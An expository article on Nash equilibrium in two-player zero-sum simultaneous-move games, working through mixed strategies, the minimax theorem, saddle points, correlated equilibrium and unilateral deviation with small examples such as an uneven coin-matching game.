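# Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum simultaneous-move games: definition, existence and the meaning of unilateral deviation

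## Simultaneous moves, mixed strategies and opposed payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A two-player zero-sum game models pure conflict, since whatever one player gains, the other loses. Bacharach (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games*, calls such games "a polar case, and a historical point of departure" for the theory. John von Neumann proved the first major theorem about them, the minimax theorem, in 1928. In the early 1950s John Nash introduced what is now called Nash equilibrium for games in general. It is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

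*A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) defines a game as a description of what the players can do and what they want. It leaves open what they will do, which a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium addresses. A player may be one person or a group acting as a single decision-maker. An action is one of a player's options.

With two players, finitely many actions and exactly opposed interests, a single table of numbers describes the whole game. Player 1 chooses a row, Player 2 chooses a column, and the number where they cross is what Player 2 pays Player 1. A negative number means that the payment goes the other way. Player 1 therefore wants the number high and Player 2 wants it low, and there is no need to write down Player 2's payoff separately, since it is the same number with its sign reversed. Such a table is a payoff matrix, and the game it describes, played once,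 is a matrix game. In general the matrix A has m rows and n columns, with the entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j. A small example, M, has two of each:

| M | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

One can think of M as a coin-matching game with uneven stakes. Each player lays down a coin. Player 1 wins two units if both coins are heads and one unit if both are tails, but pays Player 2 one unit if they differ. An MIT OpenCourseWare tutorial uses the same game with different stakes: $2 for two heads, $4 for two tails, and a loss of $3 for a mismatch.

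### Choosing without seeing

Osborne and Rubinstein explain that moves are simultaneous when no player, in choosing a plan of action, knows the plan any other player has chosen. The players can move at different times. If Player 1 writes "Row 1" on Monday and seals it in an envelope, and Player 2 picks her column on Thursday, the game is still simultaneous as long as the envelope stays shut. But if Player 2 glimpses Player 1's coin and still has time to turn hers over, the game is not simultaneous, even if the moves are only a tenth of a second apart.

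Secrecy matters in M because Player 1 gets −1 if Player 2 sees his row before she chooses, and +1 if he sees her column first. In the first case, she answers Row 1 with Column 2 and Row 2 with Column 1, and wins 1 either way. In the second, he would win 2 against Column 1 and 1 against Column 2, so she does best to choose Column 2 and lose 1.

The players hide only their choices from each other. Both know every entry of the matrix, and each knows that the other knows it. Bacharach's definition of a game includes this shared knowledge of what the players want.

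So each player has to guess the other's choice, and at every pair of definite choices in M, one player would have chosen differently had they guessed correctly. At Row 1 and Column 1, Player 2 loses 2 and would have gained 1 by playing Column 2. At Row 1 and Column 2, Player 1 loses 1 and would have gained 1 by playing Row 2. At Row 2 and Column 2, Player 2 loses 1 and would have gained 1 by playing Column 1. At Row 2 and Column 1, Player 1 loses 1 and would have gained 2 by playing Row 1, which leads back to the first pair.

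Not every matrix produces this cycle of switching. Changing the lower-left entry of M from −1 to 3 makes Row 2 with Column 2 a pure-strategy equilibrium, because Player 1 would fall from 1 to −1 by switching rows, and Player 2 would lose 3 instead of 1 by switching columns. M is a useful example because it has no such equilibrium.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A player who doesn't want to be predictable can choose an action at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Player 1's mixed strategy is a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ) of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, where xᵢ is the probability of playing row i. Player 2's is a list y = (y₁, …, yₙ) of the same kind over the columns. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, so in a game with two rows, always playing Row 1 is the mixed strategy (1, 0).

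von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, adds a detail that matters a good deal later on: the opponent may know the probabilities, but not which action the draw produced. Player 1 can announce that he will toss a fair coin to choose his row. What he has to keep to himself is how the coin lands.

Each player uses a separate random device, so row i meets column j with probability xᵢyⱼ. Multiplying each entry of the matrix by the probability of reaching it, and adding up, gives the expected payoff to Player 1:

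x′Ay = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ

The prime on x only means that the list lies on its side as a row, so that the matrix product makes sense. Take M, and let Player 1 play each row with probability 1/2 while Player 2 plays Column 1 with probability 1/4 and Column 2 with probability 3/4. The two cells in Column 1 then come up with probability 1/8 each and the two in Column 2 with probability 3/8 each:

x′My = (1/8)(2) + (3/8)(−1) + (1/8)(−1) + (3/8)(1) = 1/8

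Player 1 gains 1/8 of a unit on average. Against this y, Row 1 gives him (1/4)(2) + (3/4)(−1) = −1/4 on average, and Row 2 gives him (1/4)(−1) + (3/4)(1) = 1/2. He plays each row half the time, which again gives 1/8, but he would do better to play only Row 2. Player 2 could also do better. Against his even mixture, she loses 1/2 on average with Column 1 and nothing with Column 2, so she should drop Column 1.

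Against a fixed y, any mixture earns a weighted average of what its rows earn, so, as von Stengel notes, the best mixture earns exactly as much as the best single row. Mixing is useful because the opponent's strategy isn't fixed. In M, the opponent can reply to any pure strategy in a way that makes its user lose 1, and a well-chosen mixture prevents this.

For M the whole calculation shrinks to one formula. Write p for the probability of Row 1 and q for the probability of Column 1. The expected payoff is then

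1 − 2p − 2q + 5pq

and p = 1/2, q = 1/4 gives 1/8, as before. One pair of values for p and q leaves neither player with a better reply, and that pair is the Nash equilibrium of M.

### What has to sum to zero

Using 1/8 to measure how well Player 1 does assumes that he finds a gamble exactly as good as its average. Few people feel that way about money when the stakes are large, so game theorists put utilities in the matrix. A utility, in von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's sense, is a number assigned to each outcome so that the player prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. Bacharach defines a zero-sum game as one in which the two players' utilities add up to zero in every cell. Their preferences are then exact opposites, so they cannot both gain by cooperating.

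The requirement that the payoffs add up to zero is stricter than necessary, because a utility scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. If we add a constant c to every entry of A, the expected payoff becomes x′Ay + c whatever the players do, because the probabilities add up to 1. Every comparison between strategies stays the same. A constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number, is therefore a zero-sum game with a shifted scale. Multiplying one player's utilities by a positive number also leaves that player's comparisons unchanged.

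Abram Demski (2020), in the forum post *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, shows this with the plain game of matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Subtract 1/2 from every payoff and the game is zero-sum. Multiply the first player's original payoffs by 100 instead and the sums are 100 in some cells and 1 in others, yet both players face the same decision as before. What survives all this rescaling is a relation between the two utilities:

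u₂ = −αu₁ + β, with α greater than zero

Some looser transformations also preserve equilibria. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) allows a player's payoff to shift by an amount that depends on the opponent's action. Such a shift never alters a player's ranking of his own options, so the equilibria don't change, but it can hide a common interest. Suppose each of two players can give the other 2 at a cost of 1 to himself. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players are better off if both give than if neither does, but each does better by keeping. Subtracting 1 from a player's payoff whenever the other gives makes the payoffs sum to zero in every cell. The original players could still both gain by cooperating, so a game can have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game even if its players' interests aren't opposed.

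Conflict can also be defined by the players' rankings of outcomes, without payoff scales. Rubinstein (2005), in the lecture notes *Zero Sum Games*, calls a game strictly competitive if Player 1 likes one pair of actions at least as well as another exactly when Player 2 likes the second at least as well as the first. This definition works for pure strategies but can fail when players use mixed strategies.

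M is an example when two people who both dislike risk play it for dollars. The row player likes +2 best, then +1, then −1, and the column player ranks them in the opposite order. If they play Row 2 and Column 2, the row player receives $1 for certain. If the column player instead plays Column 1 and the row player plays Row 1 with probability 2/3, the row player receives $2 with probability 2/3 and pays $1 otherwise. He still receives $1 on average, but both players prefer the certain payment because they dislike risk. Their preferences are therefore not completely opposed, even though the dollars sum to zero in every cell.

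If the opposition extends to every pair of mixed strategies, the formula above must hold. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace this claim, which was long folklore, to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and a survey by Robert Aumann thirty years later. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou complained in 2009 that nobody had proved it, and gave two proofs for games with finitely many actions. Khan and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of games. They argue that if the players rank all pairs of mixed strategies in opposite orders, then −u₁ and u₂ rank them in the same order. Both functions are also linear in each player's probabilities. A uniqueness theorem published by Fishburn and Roberts in 1978 implies that two such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit, as in the formula.

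The formula also implies that a game for money is zero-sum in utility when both players value money in proportion to its amount, or when one player dislikes risk exactly as much as the other likes it, which is unlikely. In *The Role of Attitude Toward Risk in Strictly Competitive Decision-Making Situations*, Eliashberg and Winkler (1978) analyzed two-by-two games of this kind with a standard family of utility functions and found that intuitions from solitary gambling don't carry over. A player who becomes more averse to risk may even earn more money on average, because the opponent changes strategy in response. Eliashberg and Winkler found no simple rule for when this happens. The entries of M are best read as utilities from the start, which avoids this difficulty.

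### A penalty kick and a theft

Attitudes to risk can stop a game from being zero-sum only when there are at least three different outcomes. With two, a gamble is a probability of one of them, so players who rank the outcomes in opposite order also rank all gambles in opposite order. This is part of the reason the penalty kick in soccer is such a good example. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) treats it as a zero-sum game played once between kicker and goalkeeper, and found professionals' choices close to equilibrium. Each player picks a side, and the ball travels too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going. Each cell of the payoff matrix gives the chance of a goal, which the kicker wants high and the goalkeeper wants low. Since the chance of a goal and the chance of no goal add up to 1, the game is constant-sum. This assumes that both players care only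 about whether the ball goes in. If the kicker also minds looking foolish when he shoots straight at the goalkeeper, there is a third outcome to consider.

Theft is zero-sum in goods, since the thief gains what the victim loses, but Demski points out that such a transfer is often far from zero-sum in utility. The thief and the victim may both much prefer that the wallet change hands without a stabbing, and a game is not zero-sum if both players strictly prefer one outcome to another. The distinction matters in practice because someone who hears a conflict called "zero-sum" may conclude that whatever hurts the other side must help his own.

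## Nash equilibrium defined, and the value of the game

### Best responses

In M, Player 1's better row depends on how often Player 2 plays Column 1. If she plays it with probability q, Row 1 earns him 3q − 1 on average and Row 2 earns him 1 − 2q. Row 1 is better when q is above 2/5, and Row 2 when it is below. At q = 2/5, both rows earn 1/5, and so does every mixture of them.

A best response to an opponent's fixed strategy is a strategy that does as well as possible against it. There is always a pure best response, because no mixture has a higher expected payoff than the best single row. If several rows tie for best, every mixture of them is also a best response.

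Player 2 does the same calculation but wants Player 1's expected payoff to be low. If Player 1 plays Row 1 with probability p, Player 2 loses 3p − 1 on average with Column 1 and 1 − 2p with Column 2. So she prefers Column 1 when p is below 2/5 and Column 2 when p is above it.

Suppose each player responds as well as possible to the other. If p were above 2/5, Player 2 would always play Column 2. Player 1 would then play only Row 2, so p would be 0. If p were below 2/5, Player 2 would always play Column 1. Player 1 would then play only Row 1, so p would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p is 2/5. The same reasoning shows that q is 2/5. The expected payoff 1 − 2p − 2q + 5pq is then 1/5.

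A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it through "countering". One combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first earns the most that player can get against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition that textbooks now use, in which each player's strategy is "optimal against those of the others" when the others' strategies are held fixed. Both definitions cover any finite number of players and any payoffs.

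For a matrix game A, the definition comes to two conditions on a pair (x\*, y\*):

x\*′Ay\* ≥ x′Ay\* for every mixed strategy x of Player 1

x\*′Ay\* ≤ x\*′Ay for every mixed strategy y of Player 2

The inequality for Player 2 is reversed because she wants the payment to be low. In each inequality only one player changes strategy, which is called a unilateral deviation. Neither inequality compares the equilibrium with a pair of strategies in which both players have changed theirs.

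A player always has a pure best response, so we need to check only the pure strategies, not the infinitely many mixed ones. This takes m + n comparisons, or four for M.

In a zero-sum game both conditions are about the same number, so they fit on one line:

x′Ay\* ≤ x\*′Ay\* ≤ x\*′Ay

A pair with this property is a saddle point of the expected payoff. The name comes from the shape of a saddle, whose center is the highest point in one direction and the lowest in another. When both strategies are pure, the pair corresponds to a matrix entry that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. In the altered version of M, with 3 in the lower-left corner, that entry is the 1 at Row 2 and Column 2.

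For M itself, the expected payoff can take another form:

1/5 + 5(p − 2/5)(q − 2/5)

If either player chooses 2/5, the product is zero and the payoff is 1/5 whatever the other does. A player who deviates alone from this equilibrium therefore leaves the payoff unchanged. This satisfies the definition, which requires only that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

### What each player can guarantee

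To find a best response, a player has to know the opponent's strategy. A cautious player can ask instead how much a strategy earns in the worst case. The guarantee of a strategy x is the smallest expected payoff that Player 2 can hold it to. She needs only a single column to do her worst, so the guarantee is the smallest of the column averages. For M they are:

| Probability of Row 1 | Average against Column 1 | Average against Column 2 | Guarantee |
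|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Playing Row 1 more often helps against Column 1 and hurts against Column 2, so the guarantee is highest where the two averages meet. Player 1's best guarantee in any matrix game is the maximin:

maximin = max over x of (min over y of x′Ay)

Player 2's guarantee is a ceiling on what she pays. With a strategy y she may have to pay as much as the best row earns against it, and she wants this worst case to be as small as possible. Her best guarantee is the minimax:

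minimax = min over y of (max over x of x′Ay)

In M she reaches it at q = 2/5, where both rows earn 1/5.

Strategies that attain these best guarantees have several names. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) first calls them "safety strategies" and later "optimal strategies". The lecture-notes chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* calls them "security strategies", and Nash used von Neumann and Morgenstern's term, "good strategies".

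The maximin never exceeds the minimax. For any strategy x of Player 1 and any strategy y of Player 2, the payoff x′Ay is at least the minimum that x guarantees and at most the maximum that y allows. Every such minimum is therefore no greater than every such maximum, so the largest minimum (the maximin) is no greater than the smallest maximum (the minimax). For example, Player 1 cannot have a strategy that guarantees at least 5 if Player 2 has one that holds the payoff to at most 4, because the payoff when both are played would have to satisfy both bounds.

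The two numbers can differ if the players may use only pure strategies. In M, Player 1 can lose 1 in either row, so his best pure guarantee is −1, while Player 2 can limit her loss to 1 by playing Column 2. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives a larger example. Player 1 picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, and Player 2 guesses until she finds it, hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong guess. She pays him one unit per guess. With pure strategies, he can guarantee himself only 1, while she can limit her payment to 2.

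Random choice closes this gap. Player 1 picks card 1 or card 3 with probability 2/5 each and card 2 with probability 1/5. Player 2 starts with card 2 with probability 3/5. Otherwise she starts at one end and, if that is wrong, tries the other end next. His mixture guarantees him an average of at least 9/5, and hers keeps her average payment to at most 9/5.

When the maximin and the minimax both equal v, v is the value of the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every matrix game with finitely many actions has a value in mixed strategies. Karlin and Peres interpret this value as a fair price for playing. The value of M is 1/5, so Player 2 should ask for 1/5 of a unit before each round, and Player 1 should be willing to pay anything less.

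### Equilibria are pairs of best guarantees

In a zero-sum game, a pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if and only if x\* attains the maximin, y\* attains the minimax, and these two values are equal. Strategies that are best responses to each other therefore also give each player the best payoff they can guarantee.

Suppose that (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium, and call its payoff w. Player 2 has no better reply to x\*, so nothing she does against x\* brings the payoff below w. In other words, x\* guarantees w. Player 1 has no better reply to y\*, so y\* limits the payoff to w. It follows that

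minimax ≤ w ≤ maximin

But the maximin never exceeds the minimax, so all three numbers are equal, and x\* and y\* attain the best guarantees.

For the converse, suppose that the maximin and the minimax both equal v, and that x\* and y\* attain them. When the players use these strategies, the payoff is at least v because of x\* and at most v because of y\*, so it is exactly v. Player 1 can't raise it by deviating alone while Player 2 plays y\*, and Player 2 can't lower it by deviating alone while Player 1 plays x\*, so the pair is an equilibrium.

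The proof also works for pure strategies, provided that the guarantees and deviations are pure too. *Strictly Competitive Games* uses this to test for pure equilibria. In a matrix with rows (4, 3, 5) and (6, 2, 1), the row minima are 3 and 1, and the column maxima are 6, 3 and 5. The largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum are both 3, so Row 1 and Column 2 form an equilibrium. In M the corresponding numbers are −1 and 1, which confirms that M has no pure equilibrium.

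Nash pointed out in 1950 that, for two-person zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem. This equivalence also makes an equilibrium easier to find, because Player 1 can work out his equilibrium strategy by maximizing the payoff he can guarantee himself, without predicting Player 2's choice.

Every equilibrium of a matrix game has the same payoff, v. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If (x\*, y\*) and (x°, y°) are equilibria, then so are (x\*, y°) and (x°, y\*), because all four strategies attain the best guarantees and any pair of strategies that does so is an equilibrium.

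A game that Karlin and Peres call Submarine Salvo illustrates this, which M can't do because it has only one equilibrium. A submarine lies on two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid. A bomber who can't see it drops one bomb, and wins 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If she chooses with equal probability among the four squares in the middle of the sides, she hits with probability 1/4 wherever the submarine is, because every position covers exactly one of those squares. The submarine's captain can limit her chance of a hit to at most 1/4 by choosing with equal probability among the eight positions that avoid the center.

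He can do just as well with only four of those eight positions. He picks a corner at random and occupies it and the next square clockwise. These four positions don't overlap and together cover the whole border, so a bomb on the border hits with probability 1/4 and a bomb in the center always misses. Each of the captain's two plans forms an equilibrium with the bomber's plan, and he doesn't need to know which one she expects. He can also toss a coin to choose between them. Roughgarden (2018) notes in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

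### When the payoffs are not opposed

Both facts can fail when the players' interests overlap. Nash's 1951 article contains a two-by-two game in which the players get 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they don't. In each cell, Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Row 2 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must choose a side. Row 1 with Column 1 is an equilibrium, and so is Row 2 with Column 2. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Each player's expected payoff is −4.5 in this equilibrium and 1 in the pure ones, so the equilibria do not all have the same payoffs. Their strategies are also not interchangeable, because the drivers crash if Player 1 takes Row 1 from one pure equilibrium and Player 2 takes Column 2 from the other.

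In this game, an equilibrium strategy also may not give a player his best guarantee. Row 1 is part of an equilibrium that gives Player 1 his highest possible payoff, but it guarantees him only −10. His best guarantee is −4.5, which he gets by tossing a coin to choose his row. In a zero-sum game, if Player 2 has no profitable deviation, then she has no deviation that hurts Player 1, because her gain is his loss. Here she could hurt him badly by switching columns, and she refrains only because she would hurt herself equally. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy in such a game therefore relies on the other player to act sensibly, which he doesn't need to do in M.

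### Why the opponent's payoffs fix the mixture

At an equilibrium, all the actions a player uses with positive probability give the same expected payoff against the opponent's strategy, and no unused action gives more. If one action in use gave less than another, the player could gain by moving probability from the worse action to the better one. Nash showed that this condition is also sufficient, so it can serve as an alternative definition of equilibrium.

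The card-guessing game shows both parts of the condition. Against Player 1's mixture, Player 2 loses 9/5 on average with each of the three plans she uses. She would lose 2 on average with either of her other plans, which are to guess in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1.

Karlin and Peres solve small games by turning the condition into equations. Suppose that a two-by-two matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and no pure saddle point. Both players then have to mix, and Player 1's p must make the two columns equally costly for Player 2:

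pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d

Solving this, and the matching equation for Player 2, gives

p = (d − c)/D, q = (d − b)/D, v = (ad − bc)/D, where D = a − b − c + d

For M, D is 5, so p and q are 2/5 and v is 1/5. In the coin game from the MIT tutorial, with stakes of 2, 4 and −3, p and q are 7/12 and the value is −1/12, so Player 1 loses slightly on average even though the four entries add up to zero. The formula for p and q fails if there is a pure saddle point. In the altered M, with 3 in the lower-left corner, it gives p = −2, which is not a probability.

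The equation for Player 1's probabilities compares Player 2's columns, not his own rows, which leads to some surprising results. If the prize for two heads in M rises from 2 to 5, Player 1 plays heads (Row 1) less often, with p falling from 2/5 to 1/4. The larger prize raises Player 2's expected loss in Column 1, so she would avoid that column if he kept p at 2/5. He has to play Row 1 less often to keep her expected loss the same in both columns. He still benefits from the change, since the value rises from 1/5 to 1/2.

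In a zero-sum game, every change to the matrix affects both players' payoffs, so it is hard to tell whose payoffs cause a change in the equilibrium. Suppose a sponsor pays Player 1 an extra unit whenever he plays Row 1, while Player 2's payoffs stay the same. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the same equations still give its only equilibrium. Player 1 still plays Row 1 with probability 2/5, despite the bonus. Player 2 lowers her probability of playing Column 1 from 2/5 to 1/5, the only probability at which his two rows give him the same expected payoff, including the bonus.

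### Dominated actions

One row dominates another if it earns Player 1 more against every column. He can then discard the worse row without considering what Player 2 will do. Equilibrium requires much less, since each strategy has to be best only against the one the opponent actually uses. No equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, as Nash observed, but a game can have an equilibrium without any dominance, as M does. In the altered M, Row 2 dominates Row 1 because 3 > 2 and 1 > −1. Once Player 2 sees this, she chooses Column 2, so dominance alone leads to the equilibrium.

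Dominance often simplifies a game without solving it. In Plus One, another game from Karlin and Peres, two players each write down a whole number from 1 to n. If the numbers differ by one, the player with the higher number wins $1. If they differ by two or more, the player with the higher number pays $2. A tie pays nothing. Writing 1 always does at least as well as writing 4 or more, so the players can drop every number above 3 without changing the value. This is a weaker form of dominance, which allows equal payoffs. None of the three remaining numbers dominates another, but the equilibrium condition gives the solution. Both players write 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the value is 0.

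### When one player moves second

In M, Player 1 gets −1 if he has to show his choice first and 1 if Player 2 does. These payoffs are, respectively, the maximin and the minimax in pure strategies. Moving second can't hurt in a zero-sum game, because the second player can ignore what she has seen. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that uses a very high-speed camera to win rock-paper-scissors every time.

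The second player's advantage disappears if the first player has to reveal only his probabilities. Roughgarden describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player announces a distribution, the other responds, and chance then selects the first player's move. If the first player announces one third for each move, he wins, loses and draws equally often whatever the response. In M, Player 1 can announce p = 2/5 and still get 1/5 on average. The average payoff is the same if Player 2 has to announce instead, which is the minimax theorem stated in terms of the order of moves.

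The payoff is the same as in the simultaneous game, but optimal play differs. After Player 1 has announced p = 2/5, Player 2 loses nothing by always answering with Column 1, since Player 1 can no longer change his probabilities. In the simultaneous game, p = 2/5 and Column 1 are not an equilibrium, because Player 1 could do better by playing Row 1 every time, which wins 2.

When interests overlap, moving first can be an advantage. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the "battle of the sexes", in which two people get nothing unless they choose the same option. Matching on one option gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, and matching on the other gives them 1 and 2. Whoever visibly commits first can pick the option they prefer and expect the other player to follow.

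### A mediator who coordinates the players

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently. Aumann studied the case where their random choices can depend on each other. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, given what the suggestion reveals about the other player's action and assuming the other player obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the suggestions are independent.

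A mediator can make both players better off in some games. In Aumann's version of "chicken", both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The Nash equilibria give expected payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔). Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to yield knows the other is equally likely to yield or not, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. A player told not to yield knows the other will yield, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. Both therefore obey and get 5 on average, which is more than any mixture of the Nash equilibria can give both players.

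Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, recall that Aumann ruled out such an improvement for two-person zero-sum games in 1974. *Correlated optimin* (2026) includes a proof that every correlated equilibrium in a finite game of this kind gives player 1 a payoff of exactly the value, v. This follows from what each player can guarantee alone. Player 1 can ignore the mediator and play a maximin strategy, which guarantees him at least v, so obeying must give him at least v too. Player 2 can ignore the mediator and hold his payoff to at most v, so it can't be higher when she obeys.

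The mediator's distribution also gives a Nash equilibrium, as MacQueen (2023) shows in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*. Each player's marginal strategy is to play each action as often as the mediator suggests it to that player. If Player 1 ignores his suggestions, he faces Player 2's marginal strategy. He can't gain by doing this, so her marginal strategy limits him to at most v. By the same argument, his marginal strategy guarantees him at least v. The two marginal strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

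In M, this means that the mediator's suggestions to the two players must be independent. The mediator must suggest Row 1 with probability 2/5 and Column 1 with probability 2/5. If r is the probability that the mediator suggests both together, the expected payoff is 5r − 3/5. This must equal 1/5, so r is 4/25, which is 2/5 × 2/5, the same probability as when the players choose independently.

MacQueen's result also covers coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser notion in which players must decide whether to obey a mediator's suggestion before they hear it. If neither player can gain more than ε by refusing, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the marginal strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that the mediator chooses evenly among the six pairs that don't tie. A player who must decide in advance can't gain by refusing, because any fixed choice wins as often as it loses. But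 a player who hears "rock" before deciding knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and should switch to scissors, which wins or ties. The mediator's plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. Each player's marginal strategy is still one third for each action, and these two strategies form the game's Nash equilibrium.

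## What it means that no player gains by deviating alone

### What stays fixed

To test a deviation by Player 1, we hold Player 2's strategy fixed at y\*. Nash wrote this as a substitution that changes one entry in the list of strategies and leaves the others the same. Player 2 might well change her strategy if she noticed that Player 1 had changed his, but the definition uses only the payoff he would get if she didn't. A change of strategy counts as a single deviation even if it alters what he does at every stage of a multi-stage game.

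Player 2's probabilities stay fixed, but the column she draws does not. At the equilibrium of M, each player uses the first action with probability 2/5, so the four cells come up with these probabilities:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4/25 | 6/25 |
| Row 2 | 6/25 | 9/25 |

After any draw, one player regrets their choice. Player 1 does when the coins differ, which happens with probability 12/25, and Player 2 when they match, which happens with probability 13/25. This regret doesn't violate the equilibrium condition, which applies before the players draw. If Player 1 could see Player 2's column first, he would win 2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5, an average of 7/5 instead of 1/5. But in a simultaneous-move game none of his strategies can depend on her draw, so this isn't a deviation under the definition.

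### Why it is enough to test pure strategies

The previous section tested equilibria against pure strategies only, and a short proof shows why this is enough. Let rᵢ be the expected payoff of row i against y\*, and let w be his payoff at the pair we are testing. Suppose that no row earns more than w. Then for any mixture x,

x′Ay\* = x₁r₁ + … + xₘrₘ ≤ x₁w + … + xₘw = w

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The same argument, with the inequality reversed, applies to Player 2 and her n columns.

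This saves a lot of work in Plus One, the number-writing game from the previous section. If Player 2 writes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, Player 1 breaks even on average by writing 1, because he loses 1 half the time and wins 2 a quarter of the time. He also breaks even with 2 and with 3. Writing 4 loses 5/4 on average, and any higher number always loses 2. Player 1 can't gain with any single number, so he can't gain with a mixture of them either. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Player 2, and it is an equilibrium for both players to use these probabilities, however large n is.

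The proof relies on a mixture's expected payoff being a weighted average of what its rows earn. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, point out that this comes from assuming that players judge gambles by their expected payoffs. A mixture's guarantee is not a weighted average of its rows' guarantees. Each row of M guarantees only −1, but the right mixture of the two guarantees 1/5. So a player can check an equilibrium by considering pure deviations alone, but he can't find his best guarantee by looking at the rows one at a time.

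### Ties and joint deviations

The condition that no player gains by deviating alone allows deviations that leave the player's payoff unchanged. In the altered M, with 3 in the lower-left corner, either player does worse by deviating alone from the equilibrium at Row 2 and Column 2. Such an equilibrium is called strict, and it has to be pure, because a player who mixes must get the same payoff from every action in the mixture. In M itself, all of Player 1's strategies earn 1/5 against Player 2's equilibrium mixture.

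These ties hold only while she stays at q = 2/5. If he moves from p = 2/5 to p = 1/2, he still earns 1/5 against q = 2/5, but she can now cut the payoff to 0 by switching to Column 2. The new pair is therefore not an equilibrium, even though it has the same payoff as the old one. This can't happen in a game that Nash called strongly solvable, meaning that its equilibria are interchangeable and any change from equilibrium that leaves the deviating player's payoff the same leads to another equilibrium. He noted that a zero-sum game can have this property only if it has a saddle point in pure strategies.

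The definition ignores deviations that both players make together. In some other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain by leaving the equilibrium together. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no joint deviation can benefit both. Adding a requirement that no such deviation exists would therefore not eliminate any equilibria.

Both players may still deviate at once without any agreement, and then one of them usually gains at the other's expense. If both leave the equilibrium of M and play Row 1 and Column 1, Player 2 pays 2. She could have kept her average payment to 1/5 by playing her equilibrium strategy.

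### Guarantees and exploitation

Suppose that Player 2 chooses between the columns of M by tossing a fair coin. Row 1 then earns Player 1 an average of 1/2 a round, and Row 2 earns an average of 0. His equilibrium mixture earns an average of 1/5, as it does against any strategy, so he gives up 3/10 a round by not switching to Row 1. But Row 1 guarantees him only −1, because he loses 1 every round if Player 2 responds by always playing Column 2.

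He should take the risk only if he is more than 80% confident that she is tossing a fair coin. If he believes this with probability b and otherwise expects Column 2, Row 1 earns him b/2 − (1 − b) on average, which exceeds 1/5 only if b is above 4/5. He can also compromise by playing Row 1 with a probability p between 2/5 and 1, which earns him p/2 on average against the coin-tosser and guarantees him an average of 1 − 2p. Each extra unit he expects to earn against the coin-tosser therefore lowers his guarantee by four units.

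In M, the equilibrium strategy p = 2/5 gets exactly v against either column, so it never profits from the opponent's mistakes. In Plus One, a player who writes 1, 2 and 3 in the equilibrium proportions wins 5/4 on average from an opponent who writes 4, without having to predict that choice. In general, an equilibrium strategy gets more than v from an opponent who uses actions that do worse than the value against it, and exactly v from one who errs only in the proportions of the other actions.

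### How far a pair is from equilibrium

The equilibrium gap of a pair (x, y) is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating alone:

gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (x′A)ⱼ

Here (Ay)ᵢ is what Player 1 earns on average if he plays row i against y, and (x′A)ⱼ is what Player 2 pays on average if she plays column j against x. The payoff x′Ay cancels when we add the two gains, so it doesn't appear. Neither gain can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

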